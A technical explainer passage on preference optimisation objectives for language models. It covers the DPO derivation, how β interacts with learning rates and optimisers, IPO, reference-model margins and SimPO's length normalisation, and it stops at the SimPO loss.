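# Preference optimisation objectives for language models and the cost of tuning them

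## Preference pairs, reference models and the settings of a training run

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label for which response a person or another model judged better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use preference optimisation late in training a chat model, after the model has learnt to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to answer requests by imitating examples.

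Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, reduced this training to a single loss function (a quantity that training minimises) with one constant to set. Many variants followed, most with further constants. Choosing values for those constants in practice means training the model several times and keeping the best result. This can take a lot of compute, and it is not obvious that the more elaborate losses improve the model enough to justify it.

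### How a language model scores a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T:

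π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

The product of several hundred small probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The product is 0.09. The logs are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and they add up to −2.41, which is the log of 0.09. Since the log of a probability is never above zero, an extra token can never raise the total. A response of 300 tokens will usually have a far lower log-probability than one of 100, however good it is.

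That makes the raw log-probability hard to interpret, so many methods compare it with that of a reference model, a frozen copy of the model usually taken before preference training. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If the three-token response has a log-probability of −3.00 under the reference model and −2.41 under the policy, the log-ratio is 0.59, and the response is about 1.8 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

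The reference model normally comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good example responses and trains the model to raise the log-probability of those responses, token by token. This quickly teaches the format and manner of an assistant, but each example is only a target to copy, and nothing in the data marks one answer as worse than another. Good examples are also laborious to write, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to produce an expert one. This is a large part of the case for preference data in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO. Ideally, the SFT model generates the responses in the preference pairs. When a public dataset contains responses from another model that is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the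 result as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the data.

### Where the pairs come from

In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, a labeller talked with the model, saw two possible answers and marked a preference between them. Lambert reports that this project and some other early ones used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie because it has an even number of points. Training then used only which answer the labeller preferred, so a strong preference counted the same as a faint one. A chosen response only has to be preferred to the alternative, so both answers in a pair may be wrong.

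Human labels are expensive. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks. Teams tend to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality. Many groups therefore use a language model as the labeller.

The best-known dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which draws 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. Four models wrote responses to each prompt, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four responses to a prompt together because its scores were less consistent when it rated them separately. A common recipe for turning these scores into pairs, which Lambert describes, takes the highest-scoring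 response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the rest.

Anthropic-HH, the usual human-labelled dataset, came out of the Anthropic project. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", since labellers compared answers for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in the other. Cui and colleagues count 118,263 pairs in the helpfulness part. They report that responses there average about 95 tokens, against 305 in UltraFeedback. Any loss that adds up log-probabilities over tokens will therefore produce sums of larger magnitude on UltraFeedback, which is one reason to doubt that constants tuned on one dataset will suit the other.

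GPT-4's preference labels agree only partly with people's. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels to predict which of two responses is better, then tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness data. It picked the response people had chosen in 66.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding several human-labelled datasets to the training data, including Anthropic's, raised this only to 71.0%, so noise in the human labels probably explains a fair part of the shortfall.

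Lambert holds that preference pairs work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. UltraFeedback falls well short of this, since its responses come from a pool of 17 models.

### From comparisons to rewards

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

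P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a labeller should pick the first response about 73% of the time. With a difference of 3 this rises to about 95%, and with equal rewards it is 50%.

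Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a response is good in absolute terms. Zhao treats this preference model as a convenient approximation, because real labels also reflect tired raters, vague instructions and disagreement about values. Groups of raters can also produce cycles, in which most people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and a single reward per response cannot represent these.

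Before DPO, the standard way to use such data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov and colleagues describe in three phases. After SFT, the first phase, the developer trains a reward model, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence on training. In the last phase, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Without that penalty, the policy can drift towards text unlike anything the reward model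 saw in training, where its scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF needs several models at once and has to generate text throughout this last phase, and DPO avoids most of this by fitting the policy to the pairs directly.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it equals the average log-ratio over responses that the policy writes. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and it would be zero if the policy had not moved. If the favoured response has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, the move raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, well below the 0.4 gained. With β at 2, the penalty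 is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so the policy would do better to stay where it was. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

### Hyperparameters and sweeps

β is a hyperparameter: a constant that the person running the training chooses and that the model does not learn from the data. Preference optimisation involves two kinds, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

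Some settings are part of the loss, so changing them changes the training objective. One is β, which scales log-ratios or log-probabilities. A loss may also contain a margin γ, the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's, or weights that balance its terms.

The other settings belong to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The batch size is the number of pairs used for each adjustment, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the data. These settings affect the final model because preference training stops long before the loss reaches a minimum, often after a pass or two. If training continued to the minimum, they would in principle affect only the route to it. Training still requires these settings when the loss has no constants of its own, and "hyperparameter-free"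 in a paper's title rarely means that they are absent too.

The early history of DPO shows how much data and training settings can matter. DPO came out in May 2023, but the first popular model trained with it, Zephyr-β, did not appear until October. Lambert attributes the delay to the time people needed to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

Developers usually find good hyperparameter values with a sweep, in which they train models with many combinations of values, score every resulting model and keep the best. A full grid tries every combination, so the number of runs is the product of the numbers of values tried for each hyperparameter. If a team tries four values of each, every additional hyperparameter quadruples the number of runs.

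| What the team tunes | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Learning rate only | 4 |
| Learning rate and β | 16 |
| Learning rate, β and γ | 64 |
| Learning rate, β, γ and one weight | 256 |

If a run takes two hours on one machine, the top row costs a working day and the bottom row about three weeks.

A team can search with fewer runs by tuning one constant at a time or by trying a random sample of the grid. Tuning one at a time works badly when the constants interact, for example when the best β at a low learning rate is not the best at a high one. Lambert notes that the best β depends on the model and the data, so a good value may not carry over to the next project. A larger sweep also has a less visible effect on published comparisons. Every score depends partly on luck, and the best of 64 runs tends to have had more of it than the best of four. A method with more constants can look better for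 that reason alone, unless the competing methods get as many runs.

### The tests that rank the trained models

The benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard recur in this literature. All three use a strong language model instead of human raters to judge open-ended answers.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark took its current form. It uses 805 instructions typical of what people typed into an early public chatbot. A judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the new answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper that combines several variants of DPO, the makers of the original AlpacaEval checked it against 20,000 human judgements. Even so, long answers can easily inflate the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*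 (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's decisions from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. Then they set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. With this correction, the same swing narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which suggests that part of their earlier lead came from length. This matters for preference optimisation because several of its losses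 differ mainly in how they treat long responses.

The 805 instructions also limit the precision of the test. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error from the choice of instructions alone can reach 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two loss functions is weak evidence that either is better.

MT-Bench tests conversation. The judge reads a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, in areas such as writing, reasoning and coding, and usually grades each on its own out of ten. Arena-Hard again compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, but takes its prompts from the harder requests that users made on Chatbot Arena, many of them technical. A high score on any of the three means that a judging model rated the answers well. It doesn't measure how closely those ratings follow human opinion.

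## Direct preference optimisation and what β controls

A short formula gives the best policy for any reward, so in principle RLHF does not need its reinforcement learning phase. DPO uses this formula in reverse to find the reward under which a given policy would be best. A developer can then fit the policy to the comparisons as if it were a reward model.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the RLHF objective. For a prompt x, the best policy π is the one that maximises

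E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over responses y that the policy writes, and π_ref is the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats β as a Lagrange multiplier, which is the price that turns a fixed limit on the KL divergence into a penalty. The tighter the limit, the higher the price.

Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, both terms fit inside one average:

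E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise:

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

The next step is to merge the reference model and the reward into a single probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

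The formula raises the probability of high-reward responses and lowers that of the others, and β determines how strongly. For example, a prompt might have two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. The best policy then gives the better response a probability of 0.62 when β is 2, 0.73 when β is 1, and above 0.9999 when β is 0.1.

Z(x) is the obstacle to using the formula directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and nobody can add up that many terms. DPO avoids the sum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

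r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the example with β at 2, multiplying the two log-ratios, 0.22 and −0.28, by β gives 0.44 and −0.56. Adding the prompt-only term of 0.56 gives back the rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt-only term cancels:

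P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

Everything on the right is now something a computer can evaluate. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and to choose its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. Write Δ for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is then

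L = −log σ(βΔ)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with β times the log-ratio as the reward. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its two in advance for the whole dataset. Lambert puts the saving in peak memory at 50%.

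Rafailov and colleagues also prove that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. Any reward function equals some log-ratio reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that a real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case DPO and RLHF lead to different policies. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which favours a policy concentrated on some of the most probable responses under π*. In their analysis, DPO minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π* ‖ π), which favours a policy broad enough to cover everything π* might produce, even if some poor responses become probable too.

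The derivation also implicitly assumes a fixed level of rater noise, because the Bradley–Terry model as stated fixes how consistently raters follow the rewards. If raters are noisier, the reward difference should be divided by a noise scale s, and the same algebra then gives a loss in which β equals the KL penalty divided by s. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, notes that preference data cannot separate the KL penalty from the noise scale. A β of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 with ordinary raters or a penalty of 0.2 with raters twice as noisy.

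### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For one pair, with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, it is

∇L = −β × σ(−βΔ) × [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)]

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. It is multiplied by β and by σ(−βΔ), a weight between 0 and 1 equal to the probability that the current policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the rejected response being the better one. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same and Δ is zero. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong and falls towards 0 as Δ grows.

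(Anyone checking this against the original paper should use the formula in its main text. In the appendix the chosen and rejected responses have changed places inside the sigmoid, which would give the most weight to pairs that the policy already has right.)

The weight helps stop training from degrading the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without any such weight. When trained this way to summarise Reddit posts, the model wrote strings of repeated words. The log-probability of a rejected response has no lower limit, so without a weight that fades, training can keep lowering it indefinitely.

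Now suppose a pair has reached a gap of 5. The probability ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one is then e^5, or about 150, times what it was under the reference model. The table gives the loss and the gradient factor β × σ(−βΔ) for three values of β.

| β | β × gap | Loss | Weight σ(−βΔ) | Gradient factor | Gradient factor at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.488 | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
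| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.038 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.25 |

The policy is the same in every row, yet the loss ranges from 0.079 to 0.668. With β at 0.01, the loss is barely below its starting value of 0.693, and the pair keeps nearly all of its initial weight. With β at 0.5, the loss is close to zero and the pair has little weight left. The gradient factors for 0.1 and 0.5 are almost equal because the larger multiplier at 0.5 offsets the smaller weight. At this gap, the factor peaks at about 0.056, when β is near 0.26.

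The usual default of 0.1 for β comes from the original DPO experiments, although they used 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. These values did not come from a careful search. Rafailov and colleagues tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in a small test on film reviews to trace how reward trades off against KL divergence, but they write that they "did not meaningfully tune" β for the summaries.

### β and the learning rate

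The gradient includes a factor of β, and whether this acts as a second learning rate depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the parameters, so halving β halves the first steps, just as halving the learning rate would.

Language-model training nearly always uses Adam or a close relative instead. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Each update is

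learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, 10^−8 by default, that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, m becomes ten times larger and so does √v, and the update stays the same. RMSprop, the optimiser in the original DPO experiments, also divides by a running root mean square, so the same cancellation happens there.

At the start of training, β makes almost no difference under Adam. Every pair has a gap of zero and therefore the same gradient factor, β/2, which Adam's normalisation cancels. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the gradients 50 times larger but barely changes the updates. The cancellation fails only when β is so small that the gradients become comparable to Adam's ε. Kruzhilov estimates that the first update is halved at a β of about 0.00000065 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, and at about 0.00001 for a 2.7-billion-parameter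 model with a different architecture, trained on a version of Anthropic-HH. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 is far above both values.

Under Adam, only the β inside the weight still has much effect. It controls how quickly a pair's weight falls as its gap grows. At a gap of 5, a pair keeps 98% of its starting weight with β at 0.01, 76% with β at 0.1 and 15% with β at 0.5. If the learning rate is so low that typical gaps reach only 5 by the end of the run, the choice between a β of 0.01 and 0.02 hardly matters, because pairs keep nearly all their starting weight either way. If a higher learning rate takes the gaps to 100, pairs keep 54% of their starting weight with β at 0.01 and 24% with β at 0.02, so the choice matters a good deal. A value of β tuned at one learning rate can therefore be a poor one at another.

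In DPO, β determines the exact solution that training steps towards, so Lambert describes it as explicitly setting the KL distance. However, a run of ordinary length may stop well short of that solution, in which case the KL distance also depends on the step size.

A smaller β does not always let the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using SGD, which does not cancel the outer β. The KL divergence was largest at β = 0.002, where it reached 0.83 per token, and was down to 0.54 at 0.01. At the smallest value, 0.0005, the policy stayed close to the reference model.

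A simple model accounts for this shape. Suppose that a pair stops changing once its gradient factor falls below some tolerance t, which lumps together random noise, a shrinking learning rate and the limited length of the run. Solving β × σ(−βΔ) = t for the gap gives

Δ = log(β/t − 1) / β

If β is below 2t, the gradient starts under the tolerance and the policy doesn't move. The final gap is largest when β is about 4.6t and shrinks as β increases further. In these runs t was about 0.0006, so the peak was near 0.003. Under Adam, the low end of this curve moves to values of β that nobody uses, so in practice a larger β usually does mean that the policy moves less. The SGD result is mainly a reason not to treat β as a direct setting for KL divergence.

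A related problem with using the loss to monitor training is that it depends only on the product βΔ, so a gap of 5 with β at 0.1 and a gap of 50 with β at 0.01 both give 0.474. Kruzhilov demonstrated this on UltraFeedback, again with SGD, by doubling β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halving the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical loss curves on held-out data, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, differed by about 14 percentage points. Validation losses from runs with different β are therefore on different scales, so a team sweeping β has to score the models some other way, which makes each run more expensive.

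Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant so that it starts at zero:

(1/β) × log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

Dividing the DPO loss by β leaves the optimum unchanged, but β no longer multiplies the gradient, and runs with different values of β produce visibly different loss curves. With SGD and a learning rate rescaled to match, this should give the same model as ordinary DPO. Over eight paired runs, benchmark scores showed no statistically significant difference. The change makes tuning easier to follow but doesn't reduce the number of constants. All of these experiments used models of 2.7 to 4 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights, so the effect sizes may not carry over to full training of larger models.

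### What β means at the optimum

If training did run to the minimum, the optimiser would drop out of the picture and β would have a precise meaning. Suppose that many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefers the first. With Δ now the log-ratio of the first response minus that of the second, the average loss is

−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

Its derivative is zero when σ(βΔ) = p, which gives

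Δ = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The fitted policy predicts the right share of votes whatever the value of β, but β determines how far the policy has to move from the reference model to do so. For a share p of 0.7, logit(p) is 0.85, so the gap, logit(p)/β, is 1.7 when β is 0.5, 8.5 when β is 0.1 and 85 when β is 0.01.

A gap of 8.5 means that the chosen response has become about 4,800 times more probable relative to the rejected one, even though three people in ten do not share that preference. This change is spread over many tokens. If a chosen response of 300 tokens accounts for the whole gap, the probability of each token needs to rise by only about 3% on average. For a gap of 85, the average rise is 33%, which is a large change to the model.

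As p approaches 1, logit(p) grows without limit. When everyone prefers the same response, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the policy that minimises the loss gives the rejected response a probability of zero. The KL penalty then no longer holds the policy back, however large β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) first raised this objection in 2023, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

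This can happen even when people's true preferences are not unanimous. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so the observed share preferring the chosen response is always 1. Even with three raters per pair, a response that 80% of people prefer would win all three votes about half the time. Azar and colleagues add that RLHF is less affected because its reward model never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit such data exactly. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

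They tested the objection on a toy problem with three possible actions and no prompts. The data consisted of three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on A at every strength of regularisation they tried.

The mathematics is correct, but its practical importance for language models is less clear. Training for one or two passes over the data ends long before any gap becomes infinite, and Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. In a language model, all pairs also share the same parameters, so contrary labels on similar pairs partly offset each other, which has much the same effect as a p below 1. Neither limit applies in the toy problem. The objection is best taken as a reason why DPO is sensitive to the length of training and the learning rate, because if the labels never disagree, only those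 settings determine where the policy stops.

### IPO and its fixed target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what RLHF and DPO maximise. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both in effect maximise the average logit of the probability of winning. On that scale, raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and complete certainty is worth an infinite amount, which no finite penalty can offset.

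Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning directly. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the ordinary RLHF objective, with the reward being the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference model. This reward cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases its training method partly on IPO and gives the same reason for expecting less over-optimisation than with DPO.

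As with DPO, some algebra removes the need for reinforcement learning. The IPO loss for one pair is

L = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

Azar and colleagues write τ where this formula has β. The loss asks for a gap of exactly 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. Beyond the target it starts to rise again and training pulls the gap back, whereas DPO would go on widening it. If labels disagree and a share p prefers the first response, the average loss is p(Δ − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(Δ + 1/(2β))², and its minimum is at

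Δ = (p − 1/2) / β

| Share preferring the first response | DPO gap, β = 0.1 | DPO gap, β = 0.01 | IPO gap, β = 0.1 | IPO gap, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 85 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 220 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 460 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 1 | unbounded | unbounded | 5 | 50 |

With IPO, β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference when the labels are unanimous. Azar and colleagues show this for two actions that start with equal probability, one of which always wins. Under IPO, the winner's final probability is σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 for a β of 10, 0.62 for a β of 1 and 0.993 for a β of 0.1. Under DPO, it is 1 in all three cases. In the toy problem with three actions, IPO also stayed near the reference policy when the regularisation was strong. Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to later work.

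IPO is still sensitive to β, in some ways more directly than DPO. With one label per pair, β sets the same target gap for every pair, however much better the chosen response is and whether it has 20 tokens or 500. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this target from 5 to 50. As the table shows, the same β also corresponds to very different gaps under the two losses, so a developer can infer little about the right β for IPO from a value tuned for DPO.

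In IPO, β also affects the size of the gradient, but in the opposite direction from DPO. Kruzhilov notes that the IPO gradient with respect to Δ is −1/β at the start of training, so a smaller β makes the first steps larger. This holds for the loss as most later papers write it. The version Azar and colleagues published multiplies the square by the constant, which they call τ. This leaves the optimum unchanged and makes the first gradient −1 for any value of τ. The difference matters for SGD but hardly at all for Adam. Under Adam, DPO and IPO should take nearly identical first steps at the same learning rate, because their gradients initially differ only by a constant factor. They diverge later, as the DPO weight fades gradually while the IPO gradient falls linearly to zero at the target.

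*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability close to its value under the reference model. Both probabilities can fall while their ratio stays on target, a problem that affects most losses of this family.

### The reference model as a margin for each pair

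So far Δ has been a difference of two log-ratios. The same four log-probabilities can also be grouped by model. Let D be the policy's own gap, log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x), and let D_ref be the same gap under the reference model. Then Δ = D − D_ref, and the DPO loss becomes

L = −log σ(βD − βD_ref)

In this form, the reference model sets a margin, βD_ref, that βD must exceed before the loss drops below its starting value. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, call it an implicit margin for each instance. The margin varies between pairs because D_ref does. Some later methods, such as SimPO, drop the reference model and use the same fixed margin for every pair.

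The margin may well be negative. Suppose the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and their log-probabilities under the reference model are −220 and −200 respectively. D_ref is then −20, and with β at 0.1 the margin is −2. If training brings the policy's own gap from −20 to −15, then Δ is 5 and the loss is 0.474, the same as in the worked example. The policy has improved on the reference model, but the rejected response is still e^15, or about three million, times more probable under it than the chosen one. Part of this difference is harmless, since a longer response nearly always has a lower log-probability, and subtracting D_ref corrects for that. The rest may be a genuine bias in the reference model, and the loss does not penalise the policy for keeping that either.

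For IPO, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives an exact condition for this. If D_ref is below −1/(2β), a policy with zero loss on the pair still ranks the two responses the wrong way round. In the example, a β of 0.1 requires a Δ of 5, which leaves D at −15. A β of 0.01 requires a Δ of 50, which raises D to +30, so the chosen response ranks higher. Whether training reverses one of the reference model's rankings therefore depends on both β and how biased the reference model was to begin with.

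### Testing the claim that β leaves the optimum alone

Liao and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the margin view. They write DPO and SimPO as one loss, −log σ(βD − γ), where γ is either the reference model's margin or a fixed one. The gradient is then an average of terms of the form

−β × (1 − σ(βD − γ)) × ∇D

Training converges to a stationary point, where the average gradient over the training data is zero. The RMiPO paper divides out the factor of β in front of this gradient and concludes that β only changes the steepness of the sigmoid "without shifting stationary points". Its method therefore adapts the constant γ and leaves β fixed.

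Dividing out the outer β is legitimate, but there is another β inside the sigmoid, and it still affects where the terms balance. The optimum derived above shows this. For DPO, the policy's own gap at the stationary point is

D = D_ref + logit(p) / β

If 70% of people prefer the chosen response in the pair with D_ref at −20, the stationary point is at −11.5 when β is 0.1 and at about +65 when β is 0.01. Lowering β moves the optimum by 76 units of log-probability and reverses the policy's ranking of the two responses.

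The claim also fails with a fixed margin γ. If γ is 1 and 70% of the labels favour one response, the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel when βD is about 1.43. The gap D is then about 1.43/β, so dividing β by ten makes it ten times as large.

The claim is harmless in some special cases. If people are evenly split, the best Δ is zero for every β. If all the labels on a pair agree, that pair has no finite stationary point for β to move. But even when each pair has only one label, β generally moves a stationary point of the whole model, because the pairs share parameters. The gradients from the pairs cancel at such a point, and β changes the pairs' relative weights.

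γ may still be the more useful constant to adapt. Only experiments can settle that, but those that Liao and colleagues report suggest that β matters. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at a range of β values, its MT-Bench score varied sharply. The model did fairly well only at a β of 0.01, and at some other values it scored lower than before preference training.

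## Margins, length normalisation and training without a reference model

The DPO loss is −log σ(βD − βD_ref), where D is the policy's gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses and D_ref is the same gap under the reference model. Later objectives mostly keep this form but change one or two parts, and nearly every change adds a constant. They may divide the log-probabilities by length, replace βD_ref with a constant, or add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, and one of them drops the pairs altogether.

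### Averaging over tokens

A deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. DPO trains the log-ratio between the model's probabilities and the reference model's, so a chosen response can score higher than the rejected one on that measure and still have a lower average log-probability per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found this in almost half of the UltraFeedback pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by log-ratio. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also presents this mismatch as the problem that SimPO addresses. The argument that the mismatch matters is suggestive at most, because a chat model samples one token at a time and never compares the averages of finished responses.

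SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, replaces β times the log-ratio with

(β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The reference model disappears, and the division by length then becomes essential. In DPO, subtracting D_ref offsets much of the effect of length on the raw sums. Without that correction, a long chosen response starts far behind a short rejected one, and training can close the gap only by making long text more probable.

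To test length normalisation, Meng and colleagues removed it from SimPO in two settings, both with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the "Base" setting, they fine-tuned the raw model themselves and then trained it on the UltraFeedback pairs. In the "Instruct" setting, they started from Mistral's own chat model, generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate ranking model to select the best and the worst. Without length normalisation, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in the Base setting and from 32.1% to 19.1% in the Instruct setting. DPO scored 15.1% in Base and 26.8% in Instruct. The models trained without normalisation produced long, repetitive passages. In the Instruct setting, though, their answers were slightly shorter on average than SimPO's, so extra length can't account for the whole loss.

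Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under each trained model. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which was close to the value before preference training. DPO's reference model apparently corrects only partly for length.

Length normalisation also changes which responses have the most influence. DPO's gradient sums over a response's tokens, so a 400-token response usually has more effect than a 50-token one, whereas SimPO's gradient averages over them.

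### A fixed margin

Let d be the gap between the two averages:

d = log π(y_c | x) / |y_c| − log π(y_r | x) / |y_r|

The full SimPO loss is then

L = −log σ(βd − γ)

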